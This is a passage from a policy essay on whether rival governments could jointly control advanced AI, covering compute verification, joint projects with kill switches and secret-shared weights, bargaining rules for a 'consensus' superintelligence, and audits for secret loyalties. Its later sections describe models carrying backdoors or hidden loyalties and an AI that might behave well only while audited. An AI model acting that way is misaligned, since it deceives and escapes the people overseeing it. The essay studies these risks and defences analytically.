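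National totals are much less certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its central estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute. Trade records suggest that some may have come through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their figures for Chinese compute as a lower bound.

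Suppose that China's compute excluding smuggled chips is known to be exactly 1.3 million H100-equivalents. Adding the range of estimates for smuggled chips gives a total between 1.6 and 2.9 million. If a rival had exactly 2 million and both sides believed they had equal compute, China's real share could be anything from 45 to 59 per cent. Its chance of winning would be between 34 and 76 per cent at m = 3, and between 10 and 98 per cent at m = 10. Inspectors with access to factories and customs offices would produce much more accurate estimates, but today's estimates from outside are too rough to support a promise of parity unless m is close to 1.

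Knowing how many chips a country has does not show how it uses them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how chips are used unless it requires cloud companies to identify their customers. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because military and civilian AI are often so alike that inspectors would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. They propose that leading states and companies agree on standards, such as distinct hardware, that would make military systems recognisable. This would help verify what each side had deployed, although a state could still use civilian chips for military research.

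Inspecting algorithms is also difficult because an inspector who understands a secret method could pass it on. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company let it see confidential evidence and then redacted most of what METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk.

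Rival governments could use a similar arrangement, letting inspectors see their algorithms and report only whether the two sides were roughly level. But each government would have to trust inspectors whose evidence it could not see, and METR itself found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Chips that enforced a limit automatically, or a joint organisation that held both sides' compute, would reduce the need for such reports. Neither would stop a state from secretly developing better algorithms and running them on any chips it still controlled.

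## Whether rivals could jointly own and run one AI project

Rivals could pool their chips and researchers in a single, jointly owned AI project instead of trying to keep two projects equally capable. Neither would then have to guess how good the other's algorithms were. But they would have to divide control over one system, and two governments cannot both have final authority over what it does.

### Four kinds of control

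Control over an AI project includes the right to its income, votes on its decisions, physical possession of its chips and model weights, and the technical ability to run or stop it. Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. States can divide each kind of control on different terms.

| Kind of control | How rivals could divide it | What protects each side's share |
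|---|---|---|
| Income | In any proportion | Courts, and the goodwill of whoever makes the payments |
| Votes | In any proportion, with higher thresholds for some decisions | The losers' willingness to accept the result |
| Possession | By placing chips in several countries and splitting the weights into encrypted parts | Guards and borders |
| Ability to run or stop the system | With keys or switches that one, several or all members must use | Hardware and cryptography |

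Two states could share the income equally, give one of them 60 per cent of the votes, put most of the chips in the other, and require a key from each to run the system. While they were on good terms, they would decide by vote what the AI did. If they fell out, the state with soldiers at the data centre could ignore the votes, but it would still need the other state's key.

### MacAskill's draft treaty

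In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill drafted a treaty for a joint project. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip industry. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. Members would need the project's approval for any other training run above 10^27 operations.

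| | United States | The other eight founders | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity, which determines income | 52 per cent | 15 per cent between them | 10 per cent reserved for countries in good standing; 23 per cent for sale |
| Votes | In proportion to equity | In proportion to equity | In proportion to equity for member countries; none for companies |
| Project's chips | Half | Half | None |
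| Model weights | One encrypted part | One encrypted part each | None |
| Kill switches for the data centres | Yes | Yes | No |

A country would be in good standing if it did not attack members or train frontier models without permission. It would get a share of the profits, access to some of the models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Members would cut countries not in good standing out of all AI-related trade.

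The United States could make ordinary decisions alone, because these need only a simple majority. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, need two thirds of the votes. MacAskill's summary also requires the consent of two thirds of the founders, which would let any four of the nine block a major decision. The treaty text omits this condition, and without it the United States might be able to amend the treaty alone. If companies bought all the equity for sale, the 10 per cent reserved for countries in good standing carried no votes, and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the 67 voting shares, or 78 per cent, which is enough to pass an amendment.

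China would have little control under either version. MacAskill assumes the United States would not accept China as a founder, but would encourage it to buy equity later. If every country were in good standing, China's part of the reserved equity would be about 0.9 per cent. Even if it also bought everything for sale, it would have too few votes to block a major decision alone. Under the draft, allies would therefore share some power, while a rival would get mostly benefits and promises.

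MacAskill's main protection against an American seizure is to give every founder access to the kill switches and require six of the nine to agree before anyone can decrypt the weights. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* concedes in a note that the United States might not accept the kill switches. It suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only its own.

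Suppose the United States seized the data centres on its territory anyway. It would have half the chips and, if the contractor was American, probably most of the staff. The encrypted parts would protect a stored model, but a model has to be decrypted to run, so troops who arrived while it was running might be able to copy it. The other founders would notice if the data centres stopped responding or guards expelled their inspectors, but they might not notice an engineer secretly copying the model, because the original would still be there.

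MacAskill modelled the project on Intelsat, the international consortium that built the first global satellite communications network. The United States dominated Intelsat at first, but other members gained influence over time. The draft treaty is also an interim arrangement, under which members would agree on permanent terms by 2045 or within five years of developing AGI, whichever came sooner. The other founders might therefore have to negotiate permanent terms when the United States needed their cooperation least. Control of communications satellites never gave the United States that kind of advantage over its Intelsat partners.

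### Sharing ownership through markets

Nick Bostrom's Open Global Investment model, proposed in 2025, would divide ownership through the stock market. One or more companies, probably American, would build AGI, and investors from anywhere in the world, including the governments of rival states, could buy shares. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them.

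A company can easily separate income from votes. In one of Bostrom's examples, ordinary shares have one vote each and special shares have 1,000 each. If a company had 999 ordinary shares and one special share, the owner of the special share would get 0.1 per cent of the profits and just over half the votes. A foreign government could own most of such a company and still not control it.

Bostrom argues that property law may protect foreign partners better than a treaty. The US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property, and foreign shareholders can sue in American courts. Congress can override a treaty, however, by passing a later law. In 1943 and 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to cooperate on atomic energy, including after the war, but in 1946 Congress cut Britain off from the technology the two countries had developed together.

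But compensation protects only a shareholder's wealth. In the 1870s the United States took the Black Hills of South Dakota from the Sioux in violation of a treaty. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux about $100 million, which they have refused because they want the land back. If the United States seized an AGI company and paid China the full market value of its shares, the United States would still end up with sole control of the AGI.

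Bostrom would make seizure harder by placing some data centres and weights abroad and by letting groups of foreign governments shut down the data centres in the United States. Without these measures, his model would give a rival income and some votes, but the rival would neither possess the system nor be able to stop it. He accepts that owning shares would not be enough today to make rivals give up their own projects.

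### An organisation that controls compute

States could also put most of the world's advanced compute under an international organisation, which would develop AI at a few closely guarded sites. In one version, a powerful executive would run the organisation, as in the European Coal and Steel Community of the 1950s. If about 30 per cent of member states objected to something the organisation was doing, they could switch off the chips. The sites would be far from cities, so that as a last resort a state could destroy them with missiles without killing many people.

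Jointly owning and running one AI project would give rivals more equal control than either of the other designs, but it would also let the state hosting the main site seize more.

| Design | What the host could take by force | How others would know | What they could do at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's treaty | Half of the chips, many of the staff and perhaps a running model | Lost contact or expelled inspectors, but perhaps no sign of a secret copy | Use the kill switches and withhold their parts of the key |
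| Open Global Investment | The company and everything it keeps in the host country | A public order or lawsuit, unless the government took control informally | Sue, seize assets abroad and use any shutdown system |
| Organisation controlling compute | Most of the world's advanced chips, if one country hosted the main site | Monitoring of the site and of everything the AI does | Switch off the chips or bomb the site |

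### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its monopoly on nuclear weapons and put atomic energy under international control. The offer was based on *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which a group led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had written for the State Department. The report proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread the plants among several countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would have a clear warning and plants of their own to respond with.

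Bernard Baruch, who presented the American offer to the United Nations, warned in *The Baruch Plan* (1946) that a country might be able to build a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Other countries would have some time to react, whereas a state that seized a working AI data centre might be able to use it the same day.

The two sides disagreed about which should give up its advantages first. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to begin by revealing its uranium resources, while the United States kept its bombs until the system of control was working. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls this sequence a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could learn Soviet secrets and then abandon the plan while losing little. Henry Wallace, the US secretary of commerce, compared the sequence to asking the Soviet Union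 to show its only two cards before the United States decided whether to go on playing.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All countries would ban nuclear weapons at once and destroy their stocks within three months, which in practice meant that the United States would disarm before anyone had tested the inspections.

The Acheson-Lilienthal group tried to reassure Americans that the United States would still have nuclear plants on its territory at every stage, which would leave it in a favourable position if the plan broke down. That gave the Soviet Union good reason to worry about a breakdown. According to Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, the terms under discussion let the UN Atomic Energy Commission decide when each stage was complete. Ten of its 12 members voted for the American plan that December, so the Soviet Union could expect to lose such decisions.

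Baruch also insisted that no great power should be able to veto punishment for breaking the agreement. Critics, including Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson, thought this was pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Security Council decided. They were right about serious violations, but a veto would have mattered more for small ones, such as turning away an inspector, which other countries would want to punish without starting a war.

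The Soviet Union and Poland abstained in the December vote, which effectively killed the plan, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Putting the steps in a better order might not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Soviet government would have seen inspections thorough enough to satisfy the Americans as a threat to its survival, and that by mid-1946 both sides were negotiating largely for propaganda. Soviet documents in *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable.

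Rivals starting a joint AI project could avoid part of this problem by installing the switches and dividing the keys before the first large training run. No member would then have to give up a finished superintelligence. But each would still have to decide when to close its own project, and whoever closed first would take the greater risk.

### NATO's shared weapons

NATO shares nuclear weapons in a more limited way. Since the Cold War, the United States has kept nuclear bombs in several allied countries, including Germany, Italy and Turkey. Allied pilots train to drop them from their own aircraft, and most allies discuss nuclear policy in a Nuclear Planning Group. American troops guard the bombs, and only the US president can release them, though an ally can refuse to fly the mission.

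These controls were once much weaker. In 1960 members of Congress visiting a base in West Germany found German aircraft armed with American nuclear bombs and guarded by a single American sentry. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered code locks for such weapons, so that possessing one would not be enough to use it. During the attempted coup in Turkey in 2016, the authorities cut off the power to Incirlik air base, where the United States is widely believed to store nuclear bombs, and arrested its Turkish commander. Anyone who had taken a bomb would have had dangerous nuclear material, but not a ready-to-use weapon.

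Britain had a more equal arrangement for the 60 American Thor missiles it hosted from the late 1950s to 1963. Launching an armed missile required both a British and an American officer's key, so either government could prevent a launch.

In the early 1960s the United States proposed a Multilateral Force, a fleet of 25 ships carrying 200 nuclear missiles. Several NATO countries would own the fleet together, and each ship would have a crew of mixed nationality. A trial lasting more than a year on an American destroyer showed that a mixed crew could work.

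The allies could share the fleet's crews and costs more easily than the decision to fire its missiles. If the United States kept a veto, its allies would pay for missiles they could not use without its permission. If it gave up the veto, West Germany would gain a say in launching nuclear weapons, which alarmed the Soviet Union and some of West Germany's allies. France opposed the project, Britain was reluctant, and President Johnson stopped pressing for it at the end of 1964. If close allies could not agree on how to control the fleet, the United States and China would probably find it even harder to share command of a superintelligence.

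### Why a power to block is easier to share

The two-key system for Thor missiles worked because Britain and the United States could both hold the power to prevent a launch. They could not both have had the final power to order one, because they might have disagreed. Two states could likewise each hold the power to stop a joint AI project, and the system would run only while neither objected. If each could command the AI alone, either could use it against the other.

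Shamir's secret sharing extends the idea to any number of keys. Suppose the code that decrypts a model is 7. The designers hide it in the line y = 7 + 3x and give three states one point each: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two states can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. A state with only one point learns nothing about the code, because lines through that point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use much larger numbers and a different kind of arithmetic. With a more complicated curve, the designers can require six points out of nine.

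Secret sharing controls who can start a model, but members also need a way to stop one that is already running. Bostrom suggests that each member could regularly send the data centres a signed message, and the chips would stop unless enough messages arrived. The members would have to choose how many of them must withhold their messages to stop the system.

Suppose the project has nine members, and each has a 5 per cent chance every year of trying to stop it by mistake or because of an unrelated quarrel. Suppose also that if one member seizes the project, each of the other eight has a 50 per cent chance of noticing and acting in time.

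| Members needed to stop the project | Chance of a needless stop in a year | Chance of stopping a seizure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 per cent | 99.6 per cent |
| 4 | 0.06 per cent | 64 per cent |
| 6 | About 0.0001 per cent | 14 per cent |

These figures assume that members act independently. Allies would share intelligence and often act together, so the real differences would be smaller. A project with only two members could either let each member stop the system alone or require both to agree. If both had to agree, neither could prevent the other from seizing the system, so each would need the power to stop it alone, and both would have to accept some needless stops.

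Equal power to stop the project would not necessarily give the members equal influence. Suppose the project is worth 100 a year, and that if it stopped, state A could earn 30 a year from its own project and state B only 10. By threatening to stop the joint project, A could demand up to 90, since B would get only 10 by refusing, while B could demand at most 70. The state with the better alternative can make the stronger threat, so to keep their influence equal, rivals would need to limit what each could do outside the project as well as inside it.

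The switches also have to work when a member needs them, but a host with enough time could disconnect them or move the weights to chips that have no switches. Like parity, a power to block would probably satisfy only a government that mainly feared being dominated.

### Whether a joint project makes seizure more tempting

One objection is that a joint project would be a larger prize for anyone who could seize it. MacAskill's proposal would make the prize larger still, by funding training runs perhaps three or ten times the size they would otherwise be. A rival that lost control of the project would also be worse off than in a race, because it would have closed its own project.

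This objection is right when a member can expect to gain more by trying to seize the joint project than by keeping its share. Suppose the project is worth V and the member's share is s. If the member tries to seize the project, it gets everything with probability q, and otherwise the others shut the project down and it gets nothing. The attempt has the higher expected value if qV > sV, or q > s. The size of the prize makes no difference, because a larger project also gives the member more to lose. A member with half of the project should leave it alone unless it thinks it has a better than even chance of taking it.

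The project's size does matter if attempting a seizure brings a fixed cost, such as lost trade, whether or not it succeeds. If that cost is 30 and the project is worth 150, a member with a half share needs a 70 per cent chance of success to break even. If the project is worth 300, the member needs only 60 per cent. The temptation is greater still if sole control is worth more than all the members' shares combined, as it would be to a government that wanted supremacy. Suppose two members each get 75 from a joint project, but either would value sole control at 300. Ignoring the fixed cost, either could then expect to gain from a seizure with more than a 25 per cent chance of success.

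Defenders of a joint project can reply that separate projects are tempting targets too, and that a race gives each side more reason to steal or attack. Cheating would also be easier to recognise with a single project. Baruch pointed out that if only the international authority could lawfully do dangerous work, anyone else seen doing it would obviously be breaking the rules. MacAskill adds that a project without close competitors could slow down when safety required it, and that members would insist on checks because each would fear being disempowered by the others.

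These replies are stronger for a coalition of allies than for the United States and China. The checks depend on members noticing a seizure and acting quickly, and a project that employed people from both countries would give each side's spies easier access to the weights. MacAskill also worries about slow decisions and concentrated power, and Forethought notes that he has become more hesitant about a joint project since writing the draft. He now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up its own development only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to work out how to control it. If he is right, there is less reason to combine AI development in a single project.

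## Whether one AI system could serve rival governments

Two governments cannot both have final authority over a joint AI project, but neither might need it if they could agree beforehand on how to divide the AI's objectives between them.

Delaney, who wrote the IAPS analysis of AI deterrence, suggested that the United States and China could together build one "consensus" superintelligence. The suggestion appeared in a March 2026 comment on Forethought and finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), a forum post about early agreements. In the simpler version, each country would have some influence in the AI's "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly in which each moral view has a number of delegates who bargain and vote. In the more ambitious version, the two governments would agree only on some basic moral principles, or on a process of moral reflection. They would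 then write a "moral curriculum" with plenty of Western and Chinese texts, train the AI on it, and let the AI act on its own conclusions.

Forethought argued that even two rival systems might allow healthy competition and trade between different moral views. Delaney worries more that they would fight, threaten each other or waste resources in a scramble for space, and thinks such trades are easier within one agent than between two. Giving each government its own obedient AI would not remove the danger, because AIs that faithfully serve different actors can still come into conflict if the actors' interests diverge (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, 2025).

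Delaney accepts that no government would consider the idea today. Michael Dickens replied that if the United States and China were willing to cooperate this closely, they should agree not to build superintelligence until there was a broad consensus on how to make it safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty with a similar aim. A ban would require less agreement between rivals, because they would not have to settle on a superintelligence's goals. But Dickens also thinks a global agreement on those goals would be good once people knew how to build a superintelligence safely, so a ban would postpone the problem of agreeing on them.

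### A weighted sum of two governments' aims

An AI that serves two governments needs a rule for choosing between them when they want different things. The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about such rules, which Critch and Russell (2017) explain in *Servant of Many Masters*. Suppose that the two parties agree on how likely every outcome is under every policy the AI might follow. A policy is efficient if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other. Harsanyi's theorem implies that an efficient AI maximises

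wA × UA + wB × UB

where UA and UB measure how good an outcome is for A and for B, and the weights wA and wB stay fixed. The theorem leaves open what the weights should be.

How much each government receives depends on both its weight and how much it values getting more when it already has a lot, so the weights are not shares of the prize.

| How each government values its share | A's share if the weights are 0.51 and 0.49 | A's share if the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 |
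|---|---|---|
| Twice as much is worth twice as much | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Four times as much is worth twice as much | 52 per cent | 94 per cent |
| Every doubling is worth the same | 51 per cent | 80 per cent |

In the first row, each unit given to A adds 0.51 to the total and each unit given to B adds 0.49, so A gets everything. A weighted sum therefore protects both sides only if each values its first units more than its last. That may be true of a government that wants security and prosperity, but not of one that wants supremacy.

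Dividing objectives works best when the parties care about different things. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) describes an extreme case in which two parties who think they want the same good split it in half. If they discover that the good has two separate parts and that each party cares about only one, each can have all of the part it wants, which doubles both payoffs. Similarly, if the American and Chinese governments each cared mainly about running their own country, one AI could give both nearly everything they wanted. If each wanted to be stronger than the other, the AI couldn't satisfy both, because only one of them can be stronger.

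### When the governments expect different futures

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the parties share the same beliefs, which rival governments rarely do. Critch and Russell show that when beliefs differ, giving each party's interests a fixed weight is inefficient.

In one example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake neither has seen. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer this bet to an even split, though neither cares about the colour itself. A robot that maximises a sum of their utilities with fixed weights cannot give both of them an expected 27.

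An efficient AI has to do two things that Harsanyi's formula leaves out. It uses each party's own beliefs to judge what would serve that party, and it shifts weight towards the party whose predictions come true. Suppose that A and B start with equal weights, and that A gives some event a probability of 0.8 while B gives it 0.2. If the event happens:

1. A's weight is multiplied by 0.8, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.
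2. B's weight is multiplied by 0.2, which gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.
3. The AI rescales the two numbers so that they add up to 1, which makes the weights 0.8 and 0.2.

If the event does not happen, the weights become 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. Beforehand, A expects its weight to average 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and B expects the same for itself, so both expect to end up with more than half the weight.

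Delaney's more ambitious version relies on a disagreement of this kind. Each government presumably believes that a fair moral education would lead the AI towards its own principles, whether liberalism or socialism with Chinese characteristics, so both might value the deal highly. Forethought's proposed agreements do not require the parties to disagree about the odds.

A government that loses weight may want to leave the agreement. Suppose for simplicity that each government's share of the prize equals its weight. In the earlier example, war is worth 0.48 to A and 0.32 to B, so either would prefer war to a share of 0.2, just as either would prefer war to losing Powell's lottery. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such contracts help only if the parties are still willing to honour them after the bets are settled. Their model also leaves out any control that the parties keep over the AI once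 it is running.

A smaller bet could avoid the problem. Suppose A's share rises to 0.68 if the event happens and falls to 0.48 if it does not. Neither side ever gets less than it could expect from war. A expects 0.64 and B expects 0.48, more than the 0.58 and 0.42 they would get by simply splitting the savings from avoiding war. If the balance of military power changed, the limits would have to change too.

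Delaney thinks that a consensus superintelligence would solve the problem of enforcement, presumably because neither government could overrule it. The losing government would then have no way to leave. Both governments could foresee this, so before the AI was switched on, each would have to be sure that it could accept losing.

### Choosing the weights

*Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) notes that bargaining problems have no single correct solution. John Nash's 1950 solution maximises the product of the two parties' gains, where a gain is how much better off a party is with a deal than without one. The egalitarian solution maximises the smaller gain, so it protects whichever party gains less.

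*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example in which these rules lead to different choices. Two parties divide a pie, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. A values its share, x, in proportion to its size. B is more cautious and values its share at √(1 − x), so a quarter of the pie is worth half as much to B as the whole. The table also includes an equally weighted sum for comparison.

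| Rule | A's share | B's share | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with equal weights | 75 per cent | 25 per cent | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Nash | 67 per cent | 33 per cent | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Egalitarian | 62 per cent | 38 per cent | 0.62 | 0.62 |

B does worst under the sum because a small slice satisfies it fairly well, so the AI can add more to the total by giving the rest to A. A government that mainly feared domination would be in B's position and probably insist on the egalitarian rule or a guaranteed minimum.

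Nash's rule never leaves a party worse off than it would be without a deal, but it gives more to the party that needs the deal less. In the war example, A gets 0.58 and B gets 0.42. If A built up its forces until it had a 90 per cent chance of winning, A would get 0.82 and B 0.18. Governments that expected to divide an AI's objectives by Nash's rule would therefore have a reason to race for military strength before they signed.

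Fixing the weights at one half each would remove that reason. But A would accept half only if it expected to get less from war, so it would refuse if it had a 90 per cent chance of winning. The two sides may therefore be able to agree on equal weights only while they are fairly evenly matched.

### False reports of what each side wants

Whatever rule the governments chose, they would have to tell the AI what they wanted, and each could gain by lying. In the pie example, if B claimed to value every slice twice as much as it really does, the sum with equal weights would give B the whole pie instead of a quarter. A could exaggerate too, and the reported values would soon no longer reflect what either government wanted.

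This trick does not work under Nash's rule, because doubling one party's numbers does not change which division has the largest product. But if B hid its caution and claimed to value its share in proportion to size, as A does, Nash's rule would give it half of the pie instead of a third. Under the egalitarian rule, B would do better to claim that it was hard to please. Both rules also depend on what each side would get without a deal, so governments would have reason to bluff about their military strength, as in Fearon's account of private information.

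*Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* studies a mediator that asks each party only in which direction it would like to change the current proposal. Governments would not have to assign a numerical value to national security, but they could still give false answers.

An AI could also try to infer what governments want from their actions. Critch and Russell warned in 2017 that learning even one person's values was very difficult, and that existing methods had only begun to address the problem. Governments are harder because they contain factions that want different things, and they would know the AI was watching.

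### Values that forbid compromise

A government may refuse to accept some outcomes, whatever it is offered in return. Taiwan is an example, because Beijing either governs the island or does not. If only one government placed unlimited value on the issue, a weighted sum of the two governments' preferences would always favor that government, and if both did, the sum would be undefined.

A moral parliament limits this problem, because a government would have the same number of delegates however strongly it felt. But that government could still lose a vote on something it considered sacred. The governments could instead tell the AI to leave certain issues alone, but a superintelligence that ran much of both economies could hardly avoid affecting the balance of power around Taiwan.

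Owen Cotton-Barratt, commenting on the same forum post, wondered whether early deals should set out only general principles and leave wiser people in the future to interpret them fairly. This would make a consensus AI easier to agree to, as vague treaties often are. But each side would have less protection from an interpretation it would never have accepted.

Delaney's process of moral reflection has the same weakness. The Chinese Communist Party would have to accept that the AI might decide against one-party rule, and the United States would have to accept that it might decide against elections or free speech. Both may say they expect to be proved right, but even politicians who believe this might refuse to stake their country on it.

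### Experiments with several users

Researchers have begun to test how well current models serve people who disagree. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, gave 26 models three kinds of office work:

- Colleagues of different rank gave instructions, some of which conflicted. The model had to decide which to follow, and then follow them.
- Some colleagues had permission to see confidential information and others tried to trick the model into revealing it.
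- Several people needed to meet, and the model had to find a time that suited everyone.

The results below are scores out of 100 for three of the models. GLM-5.3 had the highest average of all 26.

| Model | Carrying out instructions that agree | Carrying out instructions that conflict | Protecting secrets | Helping people with permission | Arranging meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 94.2 | 91.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
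| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.2 | 86.8 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.4 | 82.0 | 97.0 | 72.8 | 68.4 |

Conflict made nearly every model less accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never revealed a secret, but it often failed to help people who were entitled to an answer. Some models also became worse at protecting secrets as a conversation went on. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. A consensus AI would need to be much more reliable, because it would need information about what each government would settle for and would have to keep this from the other.

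Yang and colleagues trace these failures partly to training. Most training data treats every instruction as coming from one user, and developers usually reduce people's preferences to a single score. Models might therefore improve quickly if developers trained them to serve several people at once.

These tests were also easier than serving two governments. In the first task, the higher-ranking person's instructions took priority, but neither Washington nor Beijing outranks the other. Arranging meetings was a closer comparison because everyone counted equally, and even the best model failed a fifth of the time. None of the tasks required a model to weigh one person's interests against another's, which Yang and colleagues leave to future work.

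Other researchers are working on the opposite skill, loyalty to one side. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) contains 75 test conversations in which an AI represents one party while dealing with another whose interests may conflict. *Loyal Agents* (2026) takes a similar approach with 10,298 examples, covering matters such as bargaining and financial advice. Companies have a much stronger commercial reason to develop agents that take their customer's side than agents that are loyal to both sides of a dispute.

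Experiments with AI mediators are closer to what a consensus AI would do. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) had people play sellers in a dispute with a buyer. One version of GPT-5 monitored the conversation for insults, deadlock or misunderstanding, and a larger version wrote a message when it was time to step in. The researchers told the mediator to be neutral and to guide the parties to a voluntary agreement. *ProMediate* (2025), which simulated negotiations among several parties over several issues, found that skilled AI mediators could improve how a negotiation went but did not reliably bring the parties closer to consensus. The parties in both studies were free to say no, which they would not be if a superintelligence acted on its own conclusions.

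Telling a model to be neutral may not make it neutral. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers told models that they were ChatGPT or Gemini, sometimes falsely, and measured which of the two they favoured. Instructing the models to be neutral and unbiased barely reduced their self-preference. Those models are now old, and bias towards a product is different from bias towards a country. Still, governments would want evidence of neutrality from a model's behaviour, not only from its instructions.

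### Proving that the AI has no hidden loyalty

Even if the two governments agreed on the AI's objectives, each would have to make sure that the other had not secretly trained it to take sides. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a model as having a secret loyalty when someone has deliberately made it advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this. Kwon and colleagues' *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a widely used model that looked up one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This may not have been deliberate, but it shows that a model can defer to one person without its users realising.

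Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish three ways an attacker could make a model serve the attacker's purposes. A general political bias is the easiest to find, because ordinary tests reveal it. A backdoor makes the model misbehave only when a particular trigger is present. A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty needs no trigger and works towards the attacker's goals wherever it detects an opportunity. Banerjee and Aarne think that current models cannot scheme in this way but may soon be able to.

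They recommend securing the computers used to train the model, checking the training data, examining the finished model, and monitoring what it does in use. They consider all four methods underdeveloped and warn that it may never be possible to be certain of a model's integrity.

Research on audits supports their caution. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that auditors rarely detected an implanted loyalty even when they knew whom it served, although knowing helped. Checking the training data worked better. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with hidden behaviours and found that auditors' success depended greatly on how the behaviour was trained in. A newer method, described in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), worked on all seven AuditBench models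 tested. The researchers had screened 13 and kept only those that clearly showed the hidden behaviour, so the result is weaker evidence for subtler cases.

Rival governments would have some advantages over these auditors. Each would know whom to suspect and could have its own experts present throughout training. But a joint curriculum would let both supply the training data, so each would have to check the other's contributions as well as the finished model.

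An imperfect audit could still be useful. Suppose B would get 0.42 from an honest consensus AI, nothing from one that secretly served A, and 0.32 from war. B should accept the AI if it thinks the chance of a hidden loyalty is below 24 per cent. If B's suspicion starts at 40 per cent, a clean result would lower it enough for B to accept, provided the audit catches at least 53 per cent of hidden loyalties. A would get 0.58 from an honest AI and 0.48 from war, which is a smaller proportional gain, so with the same initial suspicion it would need an audit that catches at least 69 per cent.

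These thresholds are encouraging, but nobody knows how often audits would detect a government's attempt to subvert a superintelligence. An AI that detected an audit might behave well until the audit was over. A government that had changed its mind about the deal could also claim to have found a hidden loyalty, and the other government would have trouble disproving the claim.

### What alignment methods can guarantee

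The theory assumes that the governments can give the AI exact weights, such as 0.58 and 0.42. Developers cannot do this with today's models, which learn their behaviour from training data instead of following a programmer's rules. Developers can, however, train a model to follow a written policy about whose request takes priority, and test how often it does. In the office experiments, the best models chose the right instructions about 97 per cent of the time.

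Developers cannot yet show that a model will keep the same priorities in situations unlike its tests, or when it becomes much more capable. Hammond and colleagues say that making even one advanced AI safe and ethical is far from a solved problem. Small errors could also matter a great deal. If the governments valued every extra unit equally, an AI that had learned to weight them 0.51 and 0.49 instead of equally would give everything to one of them. A firm minimum for each side would limit the damage, but the AI would have to learn that minimum from training too.

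Training could also produce an AI that served neither government. Both would lose if that happened, so they have a reason to share methods for controlling AI, as Rendall and colleagues suggest. They would have less reason to share what they know about hidden loyalties, since a government that planned to plant one would want the other to be bad at detecting it.

Forethought suggests that two parties could choose a model from a developer they both roughly trust, check that it passes agreed tests of fairness and rigour, and let its answer to an agreed question settle a deal between them. The United States and China could start with a minor trade dispute, where a bad ruling would do little harm and either could walk away. A good record would give both some confidence in the model's judgement on trade, but it would be much weaker evidence that the model had no hidden loyalty. A model that secretly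 favoured one side could rule fairly on tariffs and show its bias only on a more important question.

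## Whether an indivisible prize can be traded for other things

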